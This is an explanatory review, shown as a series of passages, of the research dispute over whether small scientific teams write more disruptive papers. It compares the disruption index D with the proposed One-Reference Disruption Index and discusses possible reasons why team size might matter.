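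In a related test on real papers, Huang and Xie shuffled the links between citing and cited papers so that each paper kept almost exactly the same number of references and citations but was linked to different papers. The shuffled citations hold no information about which papers displaced which. D still fell as reference lists got longer, by 0.0141 from the shortest lists to the lowest point, which is about 85% of the 0.0165 fall in the real network.

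Shuffling breaks up nearly all the cases where a paper cites both a work and one of its references, so N_B drops almost to zero and D becomes roughly 1/(1 + R). The shuffled scores therefore shrink towards zero but stay positive, whereas the real averages turn negative. The test confirms that N_R pulls scores towards zero, but it doesn't reproduce the movement of papers from N_F to N_B. It also doesn't show that 85% of the difference between large and small teams is an artefact, and Huang and Xie don't claim that it does.

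### PNAS and PNAS Plus

Petersen and colleagues also looked for a natural comparison between similar papers with short and long reference lists. From 2011 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) offered authors a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus, with the same review process as ordinary articles. About one in eight of the 18,644 articles published from 2011 to 2015 used this format. PNAS Plus articles cited 57 works on average, compared with 41 for ordinary articles, but had similar numbers of authors and citations.

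Petersen and colleagues used the absolute value of D as the outcome, which treats scores of 0.02 and −0.02 as the same. It therefore captures how close scores are to zero and ignores shifts from disruptive to developmental work. With team size and citations held constant, PNAS Plus articles scored about 0.0009 lower than ordinary ones, or about 0.15 of the standard deviation of 0.0065. The format had no statistically significant effect once the regression included the length of the reference list.

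The result supports the mechanism, although authors chose their own format and may have used the longer one for different kinds of work. In Petersen and colleagues' model, doubling a paper's references lowers the absolute value of D by about 0.0027, or 0.4 of a standard deviation. The 0.6 they report is for multiplying the list by 2.7.

They conclude that a significant portion of the variation in D comes from reference length, but their tables suggest a modest share. Reference length alone accounts for 0.9% of the variation in the absolute value of D among the PNAS articles and 2.1% in a wider sample of 6.9 million articles. Team size accounts for even less (0.8% and 0.1%). A weak influence on individual scores can still distort the average difference between team sizes when that difference is also small, as it is in this dispute.

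### Team size after controlling for references and citations

In their first regression, Petersen and colleagues used 3 million papers from 1990 to 2009 with at most ten authors. They estimated D over five years from the logarithms of team size, reference count and citation count, with a separate baseline for each year. Estimated D fell by about 0.06 when the number of references rose from 5 to 50. With references and citations held constant, it rose by about 0.01 when team size went from one author to ten, whereas the 2019 study had found a fall.

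The 2024 preprint extended this to 7.8 million articles published from 1995 to 2015 in the 1,000 journals with the most papers. To keep out editorials and incomplete records, Petersen and colleagues kept only articles with 10 to 200 references. They also measured each article's D against others in the same journal and year:

normalised D = (D − average D for that journal and year) / standard deviation for that journal and year

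The regression gave each team size its own estimate, so the relation didn't have to be a straight line. It included the logarithms of the reference and citation counts and the squares of those logarithms. The table gives each team size's difference from solo papers, in standard deviations.

| Authors | Before controls for references and citations | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.065 | −0.037 |
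| 10 | −0.116 | +0.014 |
| 25 | −0.256 | +0.053 |

Without the controls, D falls steadily as teams grow, much as Wu and colleagues reported. With them, the difference turns positive at about eight authors and becomes statistically distinguishable from zero at ten. The gap between teams of 2 and teams of 25 is 0.09 of a standard deviation, which Petersen and colleagues call inconsequential for policy on team science.

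Part of the small-team advantage remains in these results. Solo papers still score higher than papers with two to seven authors, a range that includes most collaborative papers. The estimated score dips slightly as teams grow, then rises slowly. Only teams of about eight or more score higher than solo authors, and the difference is small.

Petersen and colleagues used the same data to examine the reported decline in disruption over time. After they controlled for team size, references and citations, average D was about 0.0002 lower in 2006 than in 1995 and 0.00045 higher in 2015. The rise by 2015 was 0.06 of a standard deviation. They regard both trends as noise, although their sample starts in 1995, so they couldn't test for a decline before then.

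### The reply about citation windows

Lin, Li and Wu replied in 2025 that Petersen and colleagues found a positive effect because they counted citations for only five years. The 2019 study had counted citations for as long as its data allowed. Small teams' papers tend to gain recognition late, so a short window misses many of their citations. If they are right, the choice of citation window matters much more than the choice of controls.

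To test this, Lin, Li and Wu reran the 2023 regression on papers from six years, using the same controls and selection rules. They counted citations to each group through 2020, so older papers had longer citation windows.

| Publication year | Papers | Citation window |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 47,129 | 1 year |
| 2017 | 271,496 | 3 years |
| 2015 | 444,675 | 5 years |
| 2010 | 536,463 | 10 years |
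| 2000 | 344,582 | 20 years |
| 1995 | 226,358 | 25 years |

They reproduced the positive effect at five years. It turned negative at about ten years and was clearly negative in the oldest groups. They then reran the more flexible model, which has a separate estimate for each team size, on 1.4 million papers from 2015 and 460,000 from 2000. The effect was again positive with the five-year window and negative with the twenty-year one.

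The weakness of this design is that it uses each window on papers from a different year, and papers from 1995 and 2015 also differ in other ways, such as reference list length and team size. Lin, Li and Wu therefore scored 676,831 papers from 2005 twice, with a short window and a long one, and got nearly identical results. This is the most persuasive part of the reply, because only the window changes. They describe the longer window as twenty years, but they count citations only through 2020, at most fifteen years after a 2005 paper was published.

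Lin, Li and Wu answer the claim that the small-team advantage disappears after controlling for references and citations. They reran the models with both controls and longer citation windows, and the advantage returned. Their reply is weaker against the criticism of D itself, because Petersen and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that a longer window doesn't remove citation inflation. It increases N_R and the number of papers citing the focal paper in similar proportions, so R still grows with reference lists. In their simulations, D fell towards zero with both five-year and ten-year windows.

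In their reply, Lin, Li and Wu also did not rerun one of the tests they dispute, the version of D that compares each paper with others in its journal and year, saying they expected no significant differences. That version produced the estimates for teams of 8 to 25. Unlike the rerun models, it also controls for differences between journals.

Huang and Xie found that, in papers published before 1990, D fell with team size at every window from two to thirty years. A short window therefore does not reverse the relation without the controls. When they equalised the lengths of reference lists across team sizes, the relation became positive at every window, including the longest.

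### Both models on the same papers

In the preprint *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025), who had taken neither side, tested the rival models on one set of papers. A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of modelling choices, rather than one preferred model, to measure how much each choice changes the result. They used 108,322 papers published from 2000 to 2005, each with at least ten references, all indexed in the Web of Science. The indexing requirement avoids errors from missing references, but about 95% of the papers are in the natural sciences and medicine.

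They reproduced both findings. In the 2019 model, D fell by 0.024 standard deviations with each additional author, while in the model of Petersen and colleagues it rose by 0.006. Of 320 combinations, 222 gave a significant negative effect and 38 a significant positive one.

The choice of citation window had little influence on the estimates. Compared with a five-year window, counting citations up to 2023 raised the estimated effect of an additional author by 0.0017 on average, whereas Lin, Li and Wu's argument implies that it should fall. Controlling for citation counts raised the estimate by 0.0049, and controlling for reference counts raised it by only 0.0013. Comparing papers by the same author lowered it by 0.0075. These are averages over many models, so a longer window could still matter more in the particular model that Lin, Li and Wu reran. But in this sample, whether a study compares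 papers by the same author explains much more of the disagreement than the length of its window does.

Leibel and Bornmann then kept the 60 models they thought most defensible. All compared papers by the same author, controlled for citations and used a window of at least ten years. They had dropped the five-year window because earlier studies suggested it was too short, and Lin, Li and Wu agreed. The effect of team size was significantly negative in 58 of the 60 models and significantly positive in none.

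D fell by an average of 0.009 standard deviations per additional author. Going from two authors to seven would lower D by about 5% of a standard deviation, compared with a 30% gap between the median author in the sample and one at the 90th percentile for disruption. Leibel and Bornmann conclude that the small-team advantage is real in these data but too small to matter much for science policy. They assumed that D is valid, so their result describes only the size of the effect on the index, whatever the index measures.

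### Should a study control for references at all?

Only half of those 60 models control for reference counts, because Leibel and Bornmann could not decide whether they should. If long lists lower D mechanically, then without this control a difference in citation habits looks like a difference in originality. But small teams might cite less because their ideas have few predecessors. Leibel and Bornmann's example is Jorge Hirsch's 2005 paper, which proposed the h-index, a measure of a researcher's output. The paper had six references and started a new line of research. In such cases a short list is part of how a small team disrupts, and controlling for its length removes some of the effect the study set out to measure.

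Lin, Yang and Wu dispute that long reference lists lower D. Among 9.4 million journal articles published from 1900 to 2015, they compared papers with the same number of authors and found no consistent trend in D as lists got longer. This conflicts with the steep fall in D that Huang and Xie found below 30 references and with the regressions of Petersen and colleagues. The three groups used different samples and summarised D differently, which may explain some of the conflict.

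Lin, Yang and Wu also compared papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references. At each length, papers with several authors were more likely than solo papers to fall in the bottom 5% by D, and the difference was largest for teams of ten or more. Differences in the number of references can't explain this result, but it concerns only strongly developmental papers and doesn't show that small teams write more of the most disruptive ones.

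Two lists of 30 references can affect D very differently, depending on how popular the cited papers are. Large teams cite more popular work, which lowers their scores even when their lists aren't longer than those of small teams. Researchers who see D as a record of citation habits can treat this as another source of bias. Those who see it as a measure of how science builds on itself can reply that working on recent, popular problems is a large part of developing a field.

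## The 2026 dispute over a replacement index

In their October 2026 preprint, Huang and Xie argue that the small-team advantage comes largely from how D works, and that larger teams write more disruptive papers. Lin and Yang replied in a preprint the same month with Wu, who led the 2019 study. Both sides agree that D falls as teams grow. Huang and Xie found the same fall using existing D scores from SciSciNet, a public database whose creators overlap with the 2019 team. The two sides disagree about why D falls and whether a new index should replace it.

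Huang and Xie begin with the puzzle of why large teams win so many Nobel Prizes if they mostly develop existing ideas. Prize-winning papers in their data had 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for other papers from the same broad domains and decades. These figures may be consistent with large teams mostly developing existing ideas, because prize committees also reward developmental work and a few huge collaborations can raise an average a lot. Only 468 Nobel papers met Huang and Xie's criteria for scoring, and in a set of that size, one paper with a thousand authors would add about two to the average.

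### Deleting references at random

To test whether the length of reference lists causes the fall in D, Huang and Xie gave papers from teams of every size the same mix of short and long lists, a procedure they call reference balancing. Solo papers have more short lists than other papers, so Huang and Xie left those lists unchanged and used them as the standard. For each larger team size, they deleted references at random until the distribution of list lengths matched that of solo papers. They then recalculated D on the altered citation network and averaged the results of 12 random repeats.

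Balancing turned the slope of D against team size from negative to positive at every citation window from two to thirty years. Lin, Li and Wu blamed a short window for the positive effect that Petersen and colleagues found, but that can't explain this reversal. Long windows can only be tested on old papers, so the main test covers papers published before 1990, but Huang and Xie report similar results for later papers with shorter windows. They compare only the direction of the slopes, because deleting references raises D by itself.

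That mechanical rise is also the main weakness of the test, since only papers with two or more authors lose references. The size of the rise depends on which references are deleted. In the hypothetical paper with N_F = 10, N_B = 5, N_R = 35 and D = 0.10, if four of the N_B papers and 30 of the N_R papers count only because they cite one famous reference, deleting that reference changes N_F to 14, N_B to 1 and N_R to 5, which raises D to 0.65. Deleting an obscure reference would hardly change the score.

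When Huang and Xie randomly cut a paper's reference list from 20 to 15, there is a one-in-four chance that they remove the reference to its most important predecessor. The paper may then look less dependent on earlier work than it was. A solo paper that always had 15 references doesn't have this problem, because its author chose all 15.

The balancing also pools papers from different decades. More than half of the pre-1990 papers date from the 1980s, when solo papers cited 24.7 works on average and teams of every size cited fewer (20.1 for teams of four). Solo authors wrote many very short reference lists but also some very long ones. Matching the pooled mix therefore removes references from 1980s team papers to make them resemble a group that includes solo papers from the 1950s, which averaged 17 references.

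Huang and Xie call the exercise a diagnostic and acknowledge that it changes which predecessors a paper has, as well as how many. It shows that the direction of the slope is fragile, but not what the slope would be if large and small teams had written equally long reference lists. Comparing papers that already have the same number of references would avoid this problem. Huang and Xie do plot D against list length separately for each team size, and the curves have nearly the same shape and differ only slightly. This fits Leibel and Bornmann's finding that team size has a small effect on D.

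### Scoring one reference at a time

Huang and Xie's replacement for D is the One-Reference Disruption Index, or 1D. It scores a paper against each of its references separately. For a single reference r, the pairwise score is

1D(r) = (N_F(r) − N_B(r)) / (N_F(r) + N_B(r) + N_R(r))

Here N_F(r) is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but not r, N_B(r) is the number that cite both, and N_R(r) is the number that cite r but not the focal paper. The focal paper's 1D is the average of its pairwise scores. An extra reference adds one score to the average, instead of adding its citing papers to an N_R shared by all the references.

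The table applies this to the hypothetical paper, assuming that it has 15 citations and just three references.

| Reference | Papers citing both | Papers citing only the reference | Pairwise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous article | 4 | 30 | (11 − 4) / 45 = 0.16 |
| Ordinary article | 1 | 5 | (14 − 1) / 20 = 0.65 |
| Article that no later paper cites | 0 | 0 | (15 − 0) / 15 = 1 |

The average is 0.60, while D is 0.10. The famous article receives nearly all the citations to the paper's references but has only a third of the weight in the average.

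The formula is not new. *The critical role of persistent disruption in advancing science* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Computational Science*, 2025) scores individual citations and combines the scores into a measure called reference disruption. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (Deng, Ma and Liu, preprint, August 2026) sets out the calculation, which is the same as 1D. The preprint *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) also applies the pairwise formula to single citations, over five years. Huang and Xie cite the 2025 journal article for its requirement that disruptive work should keep attracting direct citations, but they don't mention the shared formula.

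Deng and colleagues paired reference disruption with a second score for how far later papers displace the focal paper. They describe larger teams' disruption as weaker, but more persistent when it occurs. "Weaker" may refer to the older findings on D. If it refers to reference disruption, the claim contradicts Huang and Xie, who find that this measure rises with team size.

In Huang and Xie's main results, the average 1D is 0.19 for solo papers and 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. It rises with team size in all four domains they examine (health, life, physical and social sciences), in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s and at every citation window. The size of the rise is less certain, because a figure note in their supplement gives it as 0.019, about a third of the 0.06 in the main text. The standard deviation of 1D is about 0.15, so the gap between solo papers and the largest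 teams is 0.4 standard deviations using the main text's figure, or about 0.13 using the supplement's.

These averages leave out uncited papers, which make up 39.0% of solo papers but only 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors. Including them would probably favour Huang and Xie's conclusion. An uncited paper scores zero if later papers cite its references, so the average for solo papers would fall further than the average for large teams.

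### Prize-winning papers as a test

Huang and Xie needed evidence that 1D measures disruption better than D. They collected six lists of papers that scientific communities had singled out and checked whether each index ranked those papers above the other 41 million in the comparison.

They summarise the results with the area under the curve (AUC), the measure that Wu and colleagues used for their expert survey. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen prize-winning paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper. A value below 0.5 means that the index tends to rank prize-winning papers lower than ordinary ones.

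| List | Eligible papers | AUC of D | AUC of 1D | AUC of reference count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computing) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Test of Time awards (computing conferences) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| *Physical Review* Milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

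1D performs best in every comparison by a wide margin. But an AUC of 0.98 is not enough to pick Nobel papers out of the literature, because on average about 2% of ordinary papers, or nearly 800,000, rank above a Nobel paper.

The last column shows that 1D does not simply measure the number of references, which separates prize-winners from ordinary papers poorly and in different directions on different lists. But Huang and Xie did not run the same check with the number of citations, which is the more obvious alternative explanation. Nobel papers are highly cited, as Wei and colleagues found, and 1D increases with citations.

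To see why, write N for the number of citations to the focal paper, a for the number of later papers that cite both it and a given reference, and b for the number that cite only the reference. The pairwise score is then

1D(r) = (N − 2a) / (N + b)

Suppose a fifth of the papers citing the focal paper also cite the reference, and 100 other papers cite only the reference. If the focal paper has 10 citations, the score is 6/110, or 0.05. If it has 1,000, the score is 600/1,100, or 0.55. Later authors treat the focal paper and the reference the same way in both cases, but the score is ten times higher in the second because the focal paper has more citations.

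Citation counts might therefore identify prize-winners about as well as 1D does. They might also explain part of the rise with team size, because papers by larger teams get slightly more citations. Neither preprint tests these possibilities.

Prizes are also a doubtful standard for disruption. D does worst on *Science*'s breakthroughs, with an AUC of 0.26, and Huang and Xie treat this as evidence against it. But most of those articles fitted existing theory, according to the classification that Leibel and colleagues cite, so an index of disruption should rank them low. 1D's AUC of 0.95 on the same list therefore needs explaining.

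Huang and Xie acknowledge that awards can reflect importance or the conventions of the people who give them. But defenders of D can't dismiss prizes altogether, because Wu and colleagues had themselves used Nobel papers to validate D.

### The sodium condensate paper

Lin, Yang and Wu argue that 1D confuses the two kinds of advance that D was meant to separate. Their main example is the 1995 paper by Davis and colleagues on a Bose–Einstein condensate of sodium atoms. Earlier that year, Anderson and colleagues had made the first Bose–Einstein condensate, using rubidium atoms. The sodium condensate was more than a hundred times larger. In Lin, Yang and Wu's view, the sodium work extended the rubidium result and did not replace it.

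OpenAlex lists 12 journal articles among the sodium paper's references. Lin, Yang and Wu quote the pairwise scores for four of them.

| Reference | Citations | Pairwise score |
|---|---|---|
| Rubidium condensate | over 5,000 | −0.59 |
| Lithium condensate | over 2,000 | −0.04 |
| A magnetic trap for atoms | about 350 | +0.89 |
| An optical trap for atoms | about 150 | +0.96 |

The paper's D is −0.55 in these data, close to the −0.58 that Wu and colleagues found in the Web of Science. Its 1D is +0.61, because most of its references are technical papers that later physicists had little reason to cite, and 1D counts each of them as much as the rubidium paper. That score is more than two standard deviations above the average, so 1D would still place the paper among the more disruptive ones if Huang and Xie answered that only the ranking matters, not the sign.

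The two experiments took place within months of each other, which makes the example less clear-cut. Ketterle shared the 2001 Nobel Prize with Eric Cornell and Carl Wieman, who led the rubidium work, and later papers often cite the two experiments together as one discovery. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, the preprint of the *Science Advances* study on simultaneous discoveries, report that D gives such discoveries conflicting scores. The sodium paper's D may be negative partly because the paper came second in a close race. Wu and colleagues also chose the sodium paper in 2019 as their standard illustration of developmental work, so its fit with D is unsurprising.

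Lin, Yang and Wu looked at 511 Nobel papers for which they could compute both indices. D was negative for 107 (21%), and 1D was positive for 106 of those. If the sign of 1D distinguishes disruptive from developmental work, the Nobel committees have rewarded almost no developmental work in more than a century.

They also offer an explanation for 1D's success on the prize test. When they ignored the sign of D, which distinguishes disruption from development, its AUC for Nobel papers rose from 0.78 to 0.89, compared with 0.97 for 1D. This removed more than half of 1D's lead. They conclude that an index does well on the test by recognising major work of either kind.

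This is a good argument against using the prize test to choose between D and 1D, but it doesn't show that D gets the direction right. Lin, Yang and Wu point out that Nobel papers are more common than ordinary papers at both ends of the D scale and rarer near zero, and they treat a score far from zero in either direction as a sign of a major advance. But scores also move away from zero when a paper has many citations compared with its references, so their result may mean only that Nobel papers are famous.

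A fairer test would be to run 1D on the papers that experts sorted into disruptive and developmental work in the 2019 survey. The survey's examples favoured D, but the survey tested the relevant distinction.

### Why little-cited references can't lower 1D

Lin, Yang and Wu trace the sodium paper's high score to a general property of pairwise scores. In the formula (N − 2a) / (N + b), the denominator is always positive, so the score is negative only if more than half of the papers that cite the focal paper also cite the reference (a > N/2).

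The reference's own citation count limits how large a can be. If it has C citations from later papers, then a can't exceed C. A negative score therefore requires

C > N/2

A reference with no more than half as many citations as the focal paper can't produce a negative score, however closely the focal paper builds on it. Lin, Yang and Wu also derive a lower limit on the score:

1D(r) ≥ 1 − 2C/N

Suppose a focal paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100. Even if every paper that cites the reference also cites the focal paper, the most developmental relationship possible, the score is (1,000 − 200)/1,000, or +0.8.

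Most reference lists include a few heavily cited works and many that few people cite. In Lin, Yang and Wu's model, the citations to a paper's references fall steeply from the most cited to the least, roughly following Zipf's law. If the list gets longer by adding little-cited works while the focal paper's citations stay the same, a larger share of the pairwise scores must be close to +1, which moves the average towards +1.

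The derivation is correct, but it applies mainly to highly cited papers. For a paper with 20 citations, any reference with more than ten citations can in principle give a negative score, so the limit rules out little. Ordinary papers get positive scores simply because it is rare for more than half of a paper's citers to cite the same one of its references. The averages of 0.19 to 0.25 by team size come mostly from ordinary papers, which have far fewer citations than they would need for the limit of +1 to matter.

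Both sides nevertheless find that 1D rises with the length of the reference list. Lin, Yang and Wu observe this among papers with the same number of authors, and Huang and Xie report it across much of the range in their data. Huang and Xie say they removed the penalty for long lists, not every link with list length, and suggest that longer lists may contain different kinds of references. Even so, a measure that rises with list length will tend to favour teams that write long lists, just as D disfavours them. Huang and Xie compared team sizes by domain, decade and window, but did not equalise list lengths for 1D as they had for D.

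Deng, Ma and Liu use the same formula and report that the reference disruption of Chinese papers has risen steadily since 2000 and is converging with that of Western countries. Longer reference lists or more citations could have produced some of that rise.

### Which predecessor should count

The two indices measure different aspects of how a paper relates to earlier work. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, since published in *Quantitative Science Studies*, that D mostly compares a paper with its most-cited reference. In a random sample of 1,000 papers, that reference received on average 40% of all citations to the paper's references, so it largely determines the size of N_R. Among 22 million papers with at least ten citations, the median paper's most-cited reference had 119 times as many citations as the paper itself.

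In their account, a high D means that a newer answer has replaced an older one to the same question, as light bulbs replaced candles. Watson and Crick's paper fits this description, since its most-cited reference was Pauling and Corey's rival structure for DNA, which was wrong. Other pairs fit less well. For example, the most-cited reference in Turing's 1937 paper is Gödel's paper on undecidable propositions, which Turing did not make obsolete.

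Lin, Li and Wu also found that 52% of highly disruptive, highly cited papers shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.4% under random pairing. This is weak evidence of replacement, because papers usually cite work in their own field whether or not they replace it.

The uniform average in 1D does the opposite, weighting a famous predecessor and a minor one equally. Leibel and Bornmann's review, *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023), describes a variant of D that goes further and drops the most highly cited references altogether, on the grounds that authors cite such works by habit. Lin, Li and Wu consider those references the most important.

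Huang and Xie also define a version of 1D that falls between these positions. It weights each pairwise score by the number of papers that cite the reference:

weighted 1D = Σ c_r × 1D(r) / Σ c_r

where c_r is the number of citations to reference r. For the hypothetical paper with three references, c_r is 35, 7 and 1 (counting the paper's own citation), so weighting lowers its 1D from 0.60 to 0.26. The change is larger for the sodium paper. The four pairwise scores that Lin, Yang and Wu quote have a plain average of about +0.3 and a weighted average of about −0.3. The other eight references would raise the weighted figure, but it would still be far below +0.61.

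The weighted version therefore resolves much of the objection about the condensate, but Huang and Xie report no results for it. Their prize tests and team-size comparisons all use the uniform average, which is the only version Lin, Yang and Wu criticise. The most useful result either side could now report is whether disruption still rises with team size under the weighted version, since this needs no new data.

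### Does D depend on the length of the list?

The two sides also disagree about whether D falls as reference lists get longer, perhaps partly because their samples differ. Huang and Xie used 47 million publications of all kinds, while Lin, Yang and Wu used 9.4 million journal articles. Wu's group had earlier advised against mixing journal articles with books, theses and conference papers, because citation practices differ between them.

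This matters most for papers with short reference lists. About 16% of the publications in Huang and Xie's data have five to nine references, the range in which D is highest. Huang and Xie set the minimum at five to exclude editorials, comments and other items that aren't research. They rejected the minimum of ten that Petersen and colleagues had used for the same purpose, because it would have removed many real articles. Some of the steep drop in D may therefore come from items that aren't research articles, although D keeps falling well beyond ten references.

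In 2025, Lin, Li and Wu counted 42 million journal articles in OpenAlex with at least one reference and one citation. The reply's journal sample has fewer than a quarter of that number, and the reply doesn't explain why. It also doesn't estimate how much D changes with list length. The whole drop that Huang and Xie measured is 0.0165, which is small on a scale from −1 to +1 but large compared with the differences between team sizes.

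Other evidence mostly supports Huang and Xie on this point. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied only journal articles and still concluded that changing reference habits distort the relation between D and citations, so restricting the data to journal articles doesn't seem to remove the problem. They advised researchers to control for the number of references.

In 2025, Lin, Li and Wu argued that D is independent of the length of a paper's reference list if two quantities are held fixed: D without N_R, and the ratio of the most-cited reference's citations to the paper's own. By their own approximation, those two quantities determine D, so list length can have almost no effect once they are fixed. But a longer list can change both of them. In the same paper, they suggested that evaluators look at the sign of D instead of its average to reduce the influence of reference length. That advice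 is hard to reconcile with the 2026 claim that D has no systematic dependence on reference length.

### Strongly developmental papers

Lin, Yang and Wu's most direct evidence on team size comes from comparing papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references. In these comparisons, teams were more likely than solo authors to write strongly developmental papers. This method avoids the main flaw in reference balancing because it does not require removing references to make the lists equal in length.

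The test at 20, 30 and 40 references covers only part of the range, though. Most of the steep drop that Huang and Xie report happens before 20 references, and D reaches its lowest point at about 30. The test therefore gives little information about lists of five to fifteen references, where solo papers are especially common and D is most sensitive to length.

The test also supports only the half of the 2019 claim that concerns large teams. Large teams could write more of both the strongly developmental and the strongly disruptive papers, and fewer of those in between. This could easily happen if their papers get more citations, because citations push scores away from zero in both directions. Lin, Yang and Wu did not hold citations constant in this test or report which teams wrote the top 5% of papers at each list length.

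## Why team size might change the kind of work done

If large teams do write fewer disruptive papers, as Wu and colleagues found, team size may affect the work because people choose and pursue ideas differently in a large group. Or the problems that need many people may also be the ones that lead to developmental papers, so that the problem determines both the size of the team and the kind of paper it writes. Researchers have proposed mechanisms of both kinds, mostly on indirect evidence. In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) list eleven proposed causes of a decline in disruption over time, including team size, the growing amount of knowledge that scientists must learn, and remote collaboration, and judge that none has emerged as definitive.

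### Risk, agreement and money

In The Conversation, John Walsh argues that small teams take more chances because they have spent less money and fewer careers depend on the project. Wu and colleagues write in the 2017 preprint that large teams may be more afraid of losing reputation and support. This fits their finding that disruptive papers are more likely than developmental ones to be among the least cited after five years. But failed projects often produce no paper, so citation data can't show how often small teams take risks or how often they fail.

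Walsh also says it is unclear whether small teams start with more unusual ideas or find it easier to change direction when something unexpected turns up. A survey could help settle this. In *Creativity in scientific teams*, Lee, Walsh and Wang (2014) asked American scientists whether a particular project had gone as planned, but used the answers to check a result about novelty, not to compare small and large teams.

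Small teams also have fewer people to persuade. Evans told The Conversation that a large group needs a common denominator to reach a consensus, and that this tends to be "yesterday's hits". Steve Kozlowski, an organisational psychologist, thinks a few committed people are much more likely than a very large group to make a breakthrough, because large groups struggle to coordinate. Coordination is harder when members come from disciplines with different assumptions.

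Larger teams may settle on ideas that everyone already accepts. The best evidence for this is the 2019 finding that they cite newer and more popular work. But nobody observed the teams making decisions, and the pattern could also arise because popular subjects attract more collaborators.

The third explanation, suggested by Wu and colleagues, is that large teams need a steady stream of funding and success to "pay the bills", which would discourage them from spending years on something that may not work. Their result on grants partly supports this. If small teams with grants are no more disruptive than large teams, the obligations that come with funding may matter more than team size.

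The weakness of this argument is that research groups pay salaries and author teams don't, and the two can differ greatly in size. Funders may also select for team size. Brett and Wang (2020), in the Scientific American essay *If you want creativity, keep the team small*, cite evidence that the US National Science Foundation is more likely to fund larger teams than equally qualified smaller ones. Some small teams may therefore be free of a funder's expectations only because they were denied funding.

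### The burden of knowledge

*The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) gives the accumulation of knowledge, rather than caution, as a reason for teams to grow. People are born knowing almost nothing, so as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can respond by studying for longer or by mastering a narrower part of their field, and those who specialise need colleagues who know the rest. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip, as Federico Faggin did.

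In Jones's model, the amount an inventor has to learn is the total knowledge in a field multiplied by the share of it the inventor masters, and learning more takes more education. If an inventor has time to learn ten units, one person can cover a field of ten units, but a field of fifty needs five people who each know a fifth of it.

Jones compared this account with 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technology categories. Solo inventors became less likely to switch fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6% increase in specialisation per decade. To estimate how much knowledge lay behind a patent, he measured the size of its citation tree, which includes the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with larger trees had more inventors. Among those with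 the deepest trees, an increase of one standard deviation in tree size was associated with about one extra inventor. Longer reference lists can't explain this, because larger teams tended to cite fewer patents directly.

The average age at which inventors filed their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, but it hardly differed between fields. Jones explains that people would avoid a field that took much more study for the same income, so inventors in fields with more to learn study for about as long as everyone else and master a narrower part of the field. The ages are less reliable than the team sizes, since they come from a public-records website that matched only a quarter of the inventors Jones looked up, and those inventors were not a random sample.

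Jones's theory explains why teams grow, but not why their work would be developmental. One possible reason is that a problem that draws on a deep body of knowledge needs several specialists, and its solution will usually extend that knowledge. If someone finds a solution that doesn't depend on that knowledge, one or two people may be enough. Small teams would then write more disruptive papers because of the problems they work on, and adding a third author to a disruptive project would not make it developmental.

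The forum post *against the burden of knowledge* argues that discoveries often bypass existing knowledge. For example, replacing the circular orbits in Copernicus's model with ellipses did not require mastering the epicycles of Ptolemy's older system. This is a fair objection to the idea that scientists must learn everything their predecessors knew. But such discoveries have evidently not been frequent enough to stop inventors from specialising. Jones found that solo inventors switched fields less often over time in 34 of the 36 categories.

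### Costly equipment

Some experiments need a large team to build and run the equipment. The paper on the detection of gravitational waves had more than 1,000 authors. Evans told The Conversation that this test of Einstein's prediction was possibly "the most conservative experiment in history". Funders are unlikely to pay for an instrument on that scale unless it will answer an established question, so expensive experiments will tend to be developmental whoever runs them.

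The need for large equipment is a convincing explanation in gravitational-wave research and particle physics, but it can't account for the whole pattern. The small-team advantage in the 2019 study appeared among teams of one to ten, most of which don't run giant instruments. Equipment also can't explain the growth of teams in the social sciences.

### Flat and hierarchical teams

Two teams of ten can divide their work very differently. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, a preprint, studied 89,575 statements in which authors reported who had done what. They separated lead roles, such as conceiving the research and writing the paper, from support roles, such as collecting data, and defined a team's L-ratio as

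L-ratio = number of authors in lead roles / number of authors

A team of ten with two leaders has an L-ratio of 0.2, and a team in which everyone leads has a ratio of 1. Most papers don't have contribution statements, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to infer team members' roles and applied it to 16.4 million papers.

Flatter teams (those with a higher L-ratio) had higher D and were more likely to write papers that combined topics in unusual ways. Their papers received fewer citations in the first ten years and more after twenty. Xu and colleagues found the same patterns when they compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for team size and the authors' career ages.

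Xu and colleagues found that teams in which everyone leads are more original than teams with one or two decision-makers. This makes it harder to blame large teams' conservatism mainly on the number of people who have to agree, because teams with fewer decision-makers should then be more original.

The L-ratio is an imperfect measure of hierarchy because the inferred ratio has a correlation of 0.66 with the reported one, so it captures less than half of the variation. Hierarchy is also hard to separate from team size, since Xu and colleagues used team size to predict the ratio and a two-author team can't score below 0.5. The evidence is stronger for D than for novelty. In the companion regressions, reported in *Quantifying hierarchy in scientific teams* (2022), adding the L-ratio increased the explained variation by 167% for the D-based outcome but by only 17% for novelty.

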